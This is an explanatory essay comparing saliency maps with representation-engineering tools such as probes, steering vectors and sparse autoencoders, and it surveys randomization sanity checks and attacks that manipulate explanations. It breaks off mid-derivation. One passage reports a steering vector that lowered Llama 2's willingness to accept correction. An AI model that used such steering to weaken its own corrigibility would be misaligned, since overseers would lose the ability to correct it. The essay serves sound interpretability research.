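# What the failures of saliency maps predict for representation engineering

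## What do saliency maps, concept probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders claim to show?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network learns its behavior from data and stores it in millions or billions of numerical weights. No programmer writes down the rules it follows, so researchers need tools that convert part of the computation into something a person can read. The best known of the older tools is the saliency map, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it drove the output. Concept probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are newer tools that work on the numbers the network computes between input and output.

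According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), researchers built saliency maps to learn why a model made one particular decision, and later studied the network's internals to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. Saliency maps did badly in a series of tests from 2017 on. Whether the newer tools could fail in the same way depends first on what users take their outputs to mean.

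All four methods can be applied to the same sentence. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave small language models prompts based on the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The natural next word is something like "great" when the gaps are filled with *incredible* and *enjoyed*, and something like "terrible" when they are filled with *horrible* and *hated*.

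### Inside the network

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer computes something from the list at each token position and the lists at earlier positions, then adds the result to the list at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the list at one position after one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues studied in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an activation has 1,600 numbers. Because layers use information from earlier positions, the activation at "movie" in "an incredible movie" can include information about "incredible".

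After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For the film sentence, we can summarize the output as the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible", which we call $S$. The gradient of $S$ is the list of rates at which $S$ would change if each input number moved by a tiny amount while the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these rates in one backward pass.

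A network applies simple nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications. In the image networks of the 2010s, the standard one was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Scoring the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the plain gradient map to deep image networks, and they started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for a class is linear, $S(x)=w^\top x+b$, the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

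$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The saliency map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for a color image, the largest absolute value across the color channels). Simonyan and colleagues used the logit as their score. When describing a companion technique that generates an image to suit a class, they noted that one can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. With text, the inputs are embedding coordinates, so a researcher must also reduce each word's vector of derivatives to one score, for instance by taking the vector's length.

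*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends a second method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, $x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$, where $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Each number in the product is a first-order estimate of how much $S$ would fall if that input were set to zero.

Both scores rest on the slope at a single point, which is a problem wherever the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absence, to the actual input:

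$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. Integrated gradients always add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

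Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* why attribution scores need careful definitions. There is one prediction and there are as many unknown scores as inputs, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem by proposing axioms. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score, and two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. Completeness alone still allows many different methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, lists a family of methods that all satisfy it and differ only in the baseline or the path.

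SmoothGrad deals with noise. Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced this to derivatives that swing sharply between images no human eye could tell apart. They proposed averaging the map $M$ over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+g_k),\qquad g_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range worked well, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye because no ground truth was available. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, noted that visual appeal often guided the design of such methods.

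Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass itself. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal arriving at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation lets $R$ through if $z>0$. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if $z>0$ and $R>0$:

$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]\cdot R.$$

The aim is to keep evidence for the class and drop evidence against it. The resulting values at the pixels are therefore no longer the gradient of the score.

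GradCAM, the method of *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass earlier, at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a set of channels $A_k$, each a small grid of activations that roughly preserves the layout of the picture. GradCAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for the channel, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

$$\omega_k=\operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k}\right),\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\omega_kA_k\Big).$$

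The result is a coarse heatmap over regions.

GradCAM needs a convolutional layer, so it has no direct counterpart for the film sentence in a transformer, but integrated gradients can be used instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "incredible" scores 2.1, "enjoyed" 0.9, and everything else close to zero. The literal meaning of the first score is that "incredible" accounts for 2.1 units of the gap in $S$ between a blank input and this sentence. A reader takes it to mean that the word mattered. That is a claim about one input and one output, and it implies that removing or replacing the word would have moved the model away from "great". People act on such readings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network relied on the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which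 a developer would presumably want to fix.

### Concepts as directions

Saliency methods pass a signal backward through the whole network and keep only what arrives at the input, though GradCAM is a partial exception. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) considered this a weakness of saliency maps for studying internal representations. Their paper, *Representation Engineering*, named the alternative and defined it as research whose basic unit is the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons, rather than the single neuron or the circuits that connect neurons. The contrast comes from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the wiring between cells and another by the activity of whole populations. Zou and colleagues divided the work into reading, which finds a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to change what the model does.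 A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, keeps that division. The practice is slightly older than the name. Turner and colleagues had already altered activations under the label "activation engineering", and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses the two terms for the same set of techniques.

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues break it into two claims, that combining concepts corresponds to adding their vectors and that the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. The activation at "incredible" would then be a sum of many vectors, including a positive-sentiment direction multiplied by a fairly large number, and the activation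 at "decent" would include the same direction multiplied by a smaller number. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts work like this, and the strong version is that all do. Researchers have shown the strong version to be false for some models. The weak version has a good deal of support, but much of it comes from the successes of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, which are themselves based on the assumption that the weak version is true.

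A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks fit in the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as each concept is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

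### Reading: the concept probe

To build a concept probe, a researcher runs a frozen model on labeled examples, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. Tigges and colleagues saved the activation $a$ at the adjective and fitted a logistic regression,

$$p(\text{positive}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot a}},$$

adjusting $w$ until positive and negative adjectives fell on opposite sides. They set 30 of their 85 adjectives aside for testing. The vector $w$, rescaled to length one, is the probe's direction, and reading a new activation takes a single dot product.

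In the film sentence, the probe should read strongly positive at "incredible". It may also read positive at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, collect the review's sentiment at that token, and later heads use it from there to choose the next word. They also tracked negation in texts such as "You never fail." With the logistic-regression direction, the reading at the negated word switched sign between the first layer and the tenth in all 27 examples, which a dictionary of word sentiments could not reproduce.

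Such a reading suggests that the concept is present, meaning that the model represents the film review as positive at this point in the computation. The researcher has shown only that this activation lies on the same side of a boundary as the activations labeled positive. Training a probe doesn't involve the model's output, so Zou and colleagues class this kind of evidence as correlation.

### Control: the steering vector

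A steering vector comes from much the same data with less machinery. Take a set $P$ of prompts that show the concept and a set $N$ that show its opposite, and subtract the average activations at some layer. While the model generates text, add the difference back in at a chosen strength $\alpha$. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives the recipe in its now standard form:

$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x),\qquad h'(x_t)=h(x_t)+\alpha v.$$

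Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model produced a declaration of love. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair was a multiple-choice question, answered once with the letter for the behavior they wanted and once with the letter for its opposite. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. They kept the multipliers small because large ones made the text worse.

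For the film sentence, $P$ holds the "incredible" prompts and $N$ the "horrible" ones. Tigges and colleagues prompted a model with a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The completions turned steadily more hostile while staying mostly coherent. The mean-difference direction was also almost the same vector as the probe's. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, their cosine similarity was 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), against less than 0.01 between either and a random direction. A researcher can therefore use one vector both to probe, by taking a dot product with it, and to steer, by adding it. The recipe is still in use. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) computes a shared sentiment direction for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models as a normalized sum of positive-minus-negative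 differences.

Steering invites a stronger claim, that the direction causes the behavior. This could mean either of two easily confused things: that adding the vector is enough to produce favorable text, or that the model itself relies on this direction whenever it writes favorable text unaided. Steering experiments directly test the first. For the second, Zou and colleagues list experiments that remove the direction to see whether the behavior suffers, or restore it after removal to see whether the behavior returns. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying real film reviews, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. They also swapped positive and negative texts' components along a single direction, leaving the rest unchanged. With the mean-difference direction, this reversed the model's classification in 82 percent of the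 template sentences and 17 percent of the real reviews, while a random direction reversed almost none of either. Some causal role for the direction therefore seems well supported in these models, though its size depends a lot on the text.

### Finding units without labels: the sparse autoencoder

Probes and steering vectors both begin with a concept that a researcher picked. A sparse autoencoder begins with none. It is a second, small network that learns to take an activation apart and put it back together, and it follows fairly directly from the two hypotheses above: if an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one might recover the stock by looking for the directions that rebuild many activations economically. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic version in three lines. For an activation $z$ with $d$ numbers,

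$$f=\sigma(zW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat z=fW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad L=\|z-\hat z\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The encoder turns $z$ into a much longer list $f$, with one entry per latent, and a ReLU or similar function $\sigma$ sets many entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for each active latent. The loss $L$ penalizes bad reconstruction and, through $\lambda$, large or numerous entries in $f$. The dictionaries can be very large, and Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million latents.

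Each latent initially has a number but no name. To interpret it, a researcher looks for what the passages that activate it most have in common, or checks which output words its decoder direction favors. Shu and colleagues show a latent that responds to a passage about starch and cooking and whose decoder direction favors words like "food" and "consumer", so it is natural to call it a food feature. In the film sentence, a sparse autoencoder would decompose the activation at "incredible" into perhaps a few dozen active latents. If one of them were active mostly on praise in reviews, the researcher might label it "enthusiastic praise".

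Zou and colleagues distinguish representation engineering from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network piece by piece. Sparse autoencoders came from mechanistic interpretability, but they belong in this comparison because people use their features in the same two ways, for reading and for steering. The value of the "enthusiastic praise" latent on a new text is a reading, like a probe's score. Adding a multiple of the latent's decoder row to the residual stream is steering, with a vector from the dictionary instead of from contrasting prompts.

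A named sparse autoencoder feature can lead people to conclude that the model uses it as a unit of computation. This is a much stronger claim than a probe's reading or a successful steering run suggests, because it concerns how the model itself divides up its work, including divisions that no researcher thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues recall that researchers at first hoped sparse autoencoders would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. But the training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few latents. The claim that a named latent is one of the model's own units also rests on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, and on a description that somebody wrote after reading examples that activate the latent.

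## Why did some saliency maps barely change when the network was randomized?

An explanation of a trained network should depend on the training. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys the network's ability to classify, so the explanation of how it classified should change too. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests and ran them on the standard saliency methods. Some of the maps hardly changed. Such maps are model-independent, meaning they stay much the same without the learned weights, so they can't be used to find out what the network learned.

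### Randomizing the weights, then the labels

The model randomization test compares the map for a trained network with the map for a network of the same design but with random weights, using the same image. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the weights in steps from the output layer down, computing a new map after each step, until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet photograph classifier. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer's weights and left the others unchanged, to see how much the map depended on that layer. They repeated both on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing).

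In the label randomization test, a new network trains on shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95 percent of them. This network has memorized its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. Its weights are trained, but they contain no information about what distinguishes a 3 from other digits. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain the relation between images and labels.

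The choice of similarity measure mattered a lot. Spearman rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the two rankings. Adebayo and colleagues computed it both with the signs kept and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

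The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed both when the weights were randomized and when the labels were. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. GradCAM's result was less clear than the summary suggests, though. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the methods that failed.

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Neither showed any change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map looked practically the same with trained weights as with completely random ones. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided maps did change somewhat, but they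 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer would probably have found them plausible.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave intermediate results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and similarity of edge histograms all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

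Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Its output looked very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The outline of a bird seems like a good reason to classify an image as "bird", so a viewer who already knows the answer tends to accept the outline as an explanation.

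Part of this resemblance comes from convolution itself. Take a network with one 3×3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over the whole image. Let $a_q$ be 1 if the filter's response at position $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{q\in N(p)}a_q\,w_{p-q},$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3×3 block of positions around $p$ and $w_{p-q}$ is the filter weight that falls on $p$ when the filter is centered at $q$. The gradient therefore depends only on the on-off pattern in the pixel's immediate neighborhood. In a uniform region every pixel has the same pattern and gets the same score. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up, even with a random filter.

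### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network that has learned nothing. Consider one patch $y$ of the image, $N$ random filters $w_i$ followed by ReLUs, and random weights $v_i$ that connect the filters to the score for some class. Up to a scale factor, the patch's part of the saliency map is

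$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(v_i)\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\,w_i,$$

where $h(v)=v$ for the plain gradient and $h(v)=\max(v,0)$ for guided backpropagation.

Only filters with $w_i\cdot y>0$ enter the sum. These all point partly in the direction of the patch and are random in every other direction. If the weights $h(v_i)$ are never negative, as in guided backpropagation, the random parts cancel and the shared part adds up, so the sum points along $y$ and the map reproduces the patch. With the plain gradient, the weights are negative as often as positive, so the shared part cancels too and only noise remains. Across all patches, guided backpropagation therefore approximately returns the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. For 3×3 patches with three color channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters.

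The argument extends to deep networks with random weights. In trained networks, guided maps recover the image only partially, because the learned filters lie in a narrower range of directions and patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. Still, when Nie and colleagues used a trained network to compute guided maps of a tabby cat photograph for several randomly chosen classes, the maps barely differed, while the plain gradient's maps differed greatly.

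Other methods that alter the backward pass fail for a related reason. One family is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which hands the output score down from each layer to the one below in proportion to what each unit contributed. Some of its rules count only positive contributions, so the backward pass becomes a product of matrices without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that such a product, apart from special cases, approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the chain gets longer, because its columns turn toward a common direction. If $v$ is the signal that starts at the top, then

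$$M_1M_2\cdots M_n\approx a\,b^\top\quad\Rightarrow\quad M_1M_2\cdots M_n\,v\approx(b\cdot v)\,a.$$

The pattern $a$ is then the same for every $v$. The class affects the pixels only through the number $b\cdot v$, and rescaling the map for display removes that too. The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals but keeps the network's negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives an explanation that covers guided backpropagation and needs milder assumptions.

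### The outline of a digit

Integrated gradients doesn't modify the backward pass, so it needs a different explanation. An MNIST image, for example, has 784 pixels, and about 80 percent of them are black, with value 0. The usual baseline is also black, so the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero at every black pixel. The score at those pixels is therefore zero for any network.

Suppose a pixel on the stroke has brightness 0.9, and the average slope there is −2 in the trained network and 1.5 in a random one (these numbers are invented). Multiplying brightness by slope gives scores of −1.8 and 1.35. The pixel counts against the class in the trained network and for it in the random one, but a picture of absolute values shows it as bright in both cases. Over the whole image, that picture looks like the digit.

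The shared zeros also inflate the rank correlation. Let a fraction $p$ of the pixels be zero in both maps, and let the scores elsewhere be positive and completely unrelated. The zeros tie for last place in both orders and all other pixels rank above them, so the two orders agree on which pixels belong to the digit. For a large image the correlation works out to

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2},$$

or 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 percent are.

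This arithmetic led to an early dispute. Before the larger study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had claimed more broadly that explanations from random and trained networks are similar, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...* (2018), rerunning the cascade on 50 digits. With absolute values over all pixels, the correlation between the original and randomized networks' maps stayed close to 1. Over the nonzero pixels alone, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random and leveled off around 0.4. With signs kept, it went to 0. Multiplying by the input explains even the 0.4. Bright pixels enlarge whatever slope they multiply, so two maps that consist of the same digit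 times unrelated random numbers correlate at about 0.42.

So the scores of integrated gradients do depend on the trained network, but the usual pictures of them hide this. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this is a problem, since users of image models look at the pictures, not the numbers. They recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. They also pointed out that rescaling each picture to full brightness hides the size of the scores, whose sum shrinks toward zero as the network becomes random. The larger study included the signed correlation and narrowed the criticism of integrated gradients to what people can tell by looking at the pictures.

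Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication contributes by leaving it out. For Inception, SSIM between the original and randomized maps fell to about half, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade on. For BERT, a language model that classified the sentiment of short texts, integrated gradients changed after randomization with or without the multiplication, and the median similarity was near zero. An embedding has no outline to copy, and summing its coordinates' scores into one score per word lets positive and negative parts cancel. The outline problem therefore mostly affects images, and it probably wouldn't affect the scores for "incredible" and "enjoyed" in the film sentence.

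### A random network may be right about where the digit is

The tests assume that the correct map for a trained network differs from the map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned this assumption in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit, and a trained network should rely on it too because the label depends on it. The maps for both networks may therefore be similar and correct. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show a single centered object, may have the same problem.

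They treated the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines what the trained model learned and also which images one tests it on. To remove the distortion, they proposed comparing trained and random models across all the tasks $t$ in which an image $x$ could occur:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random model.

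Then they built tasks on which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they picked half of the digits at random and deleted the bottom half of each, and the network had to tell whether an image was intact. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99 percent accuracy. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In every task, guided backpropagation produced different maps for the trained networks than for random ones, and in the tasks with two objects its maps for the trained networks marked the object that the label depended on.

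This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The result matters less for ordinary photographs, where someone debugging a classifier still gets a picture that an untrained network would also have produced. The proposed criterion is easy to meet, because a difference on a single task is normally enough to make the sum nonzero. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They did not claim to have shown that guided backpropagation is a good method.

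The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On their visual rating of how much the maps changed, all four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 with Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation passed on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, which leaves the method nothing to modify and reduces it to the plain gradient. This fits Nie and colleagues' explanation that the redrawing comes from how guided backpropagation treats ReLUs.

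### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found faults in the measurement and in the cascade. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, SSIM is a product of two factors. One compares the average scores and is never larger than 1. The other compares the patterns:

$$\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)+c}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+c},$$

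where $c$ is a small constant. If one map is noise, the covariance is about zero and the whole product is close to zero. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had shown the same thing, and they took it as a sign that their measures worked. It also means that a method which outputs fresh noise every time gets the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's good performance may come from its noisiness. The similarity score alone can't tell noise from dependence on the weights.

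The cascade randomizes layers from the top down, which is a problem because a faithful map should keep some of its shape as long as the lower layers keep their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no layers above them can respond to it, random or not, and the lake should stay blank in the map. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve still more of the map's shape. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the network itself had hardly changed.

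Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. A theorem in the same paper shows that the less active group has at most about a 6 percent chance of contributing more than the more active one to a positive sum.

These arguments explain why a good map may change slowly during the cascade. They explain guided backpropagation's worst result less well, because its map stayed the same even when every weight was random and no learned lower layers remained. The explanation by Nie and colleagues does account for that result.

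Binder and colleagues had another reason to distrust the ranking. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one after another and recorded how far the network's output dropped. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. A method that failed under randomization was thus better at finding regions that mattered to the output. The two results are compatible because the object is what matters in most ImageNet photographs, so a method that only redraws the most prominent shapes could do well on this test.

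*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes fixes to the test. Its Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and it randomizes the network from the bottom up. With the noise reduced, the gradient-based methods scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to explain only part of the original difference.

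The Efficient version gives up comparing maps with each other. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the histogram of scores in a map $e$, then again in the map $\hat e$ after every layer has become random, and reports the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The idea is that a fully random network gives less certain outputs, so its maps should be less orderly. In this version of the test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. A control method that assigns scores at random ranked lower than in the original test, but not always last. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The repaired versions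 usually scored higher than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs.

### What a pass and a fail license

It seems best to follow Binder and colleagues and use the model randomization test as a pass-or-fail check, without ranking the methods that pass. For a failure to count, the comparison should keep the signs of the scores, randomize every layer, and use an image on which trained and untrained networks ought to differ. If a map still doesn't change under those conditions, it isn't evidence of what that network learned about that kind of image. The failure applies only to that combination of method, network and task. Guided backpropagation, for example, fails on the bone X-rays but passes on the espresso and the baboon. Similarly, a map that doesn't change when the network is trained on shuffled labels isn't evidence about the relation between images and labels,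 whatever else it depends on.

We can conclude much less from a pass than from a failure. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the program would pass with an excellent (very low) similarity score, even though the map would contain no information about the image. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, and so passed the yes-or-no version of the test, but all of them scored poorly in absolute terms.

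A random network also preserves a lot of information about the image through its architecture alone. The 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites a 2016 result by Alain and Bengio, who reached a test error of 2 percent on MNIST using features from an untrained convolutional network. A map that doesn't change under randomization may therefore contain real information about the input and the architecture. The same possibility complicates the randomization test for sparse autoencoders.

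## How can a saliency map change while the prediction stays the same?

In a randomization test, the network changes completely, and a good map should change with it. Researchers have also run the opposite test, holding the prediction almost fixed while trying to change the map. A map they can change at will is manipulable. They have changed maps by slightly altering the input, slightly retraining the weights, and rewriting the network so that different arithmetic gives exactly the same predictions. A changed map can mean that the method is faulty, or that it correctly describes a network whose slopes change abruptly from one input to the next.

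### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, started from 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They limited the change in each pixel to an amount too small for a viewer to notice (8 brightness levels in their main examples) and searched for the change that altered the map most without altering the label. The search took up to 300 steps, each adjusting every pixel slightly to make the map less like the original. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's center of mass away from its original position, and a targeted version moved the scores into a region the attacker chose. On a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted version shifted the focus of the maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labeled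 the photograph "trailer truck".

When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 levels at each pixel, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. The maps' overall shape stayed mostly intact under this random noise. The designed perturbations changed the maps much more. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate, though the attacks worked on it too.

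Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal. They took two photographs, computed the map of one, and perturbed the other until its map matched. With $h$ for the map, $h^t$ for the target map and $g$ for the network's output, the search minimized

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the outputs for all classes close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping only the predicted label the same. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on a VGG-16 network with 100 images for each of six saliency methods. No classification changed, the median change in the output was around 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. One altered photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another altered image produced a map that spelled out "this explanation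 was manipulated".

Guided backpropagation, one of the six methods, produces maps of ordinary photographs that barely depend on the weights, yet an attacker can still change them by altering the input. GradCAM passed the randomization test, but the retraining experiments below show that it is easy to manipulate, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### Why a tiny step can turn the gradient

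For a small step $\delta$ away from an input $x$, the output and its gradient are approximately

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H\delta.$$

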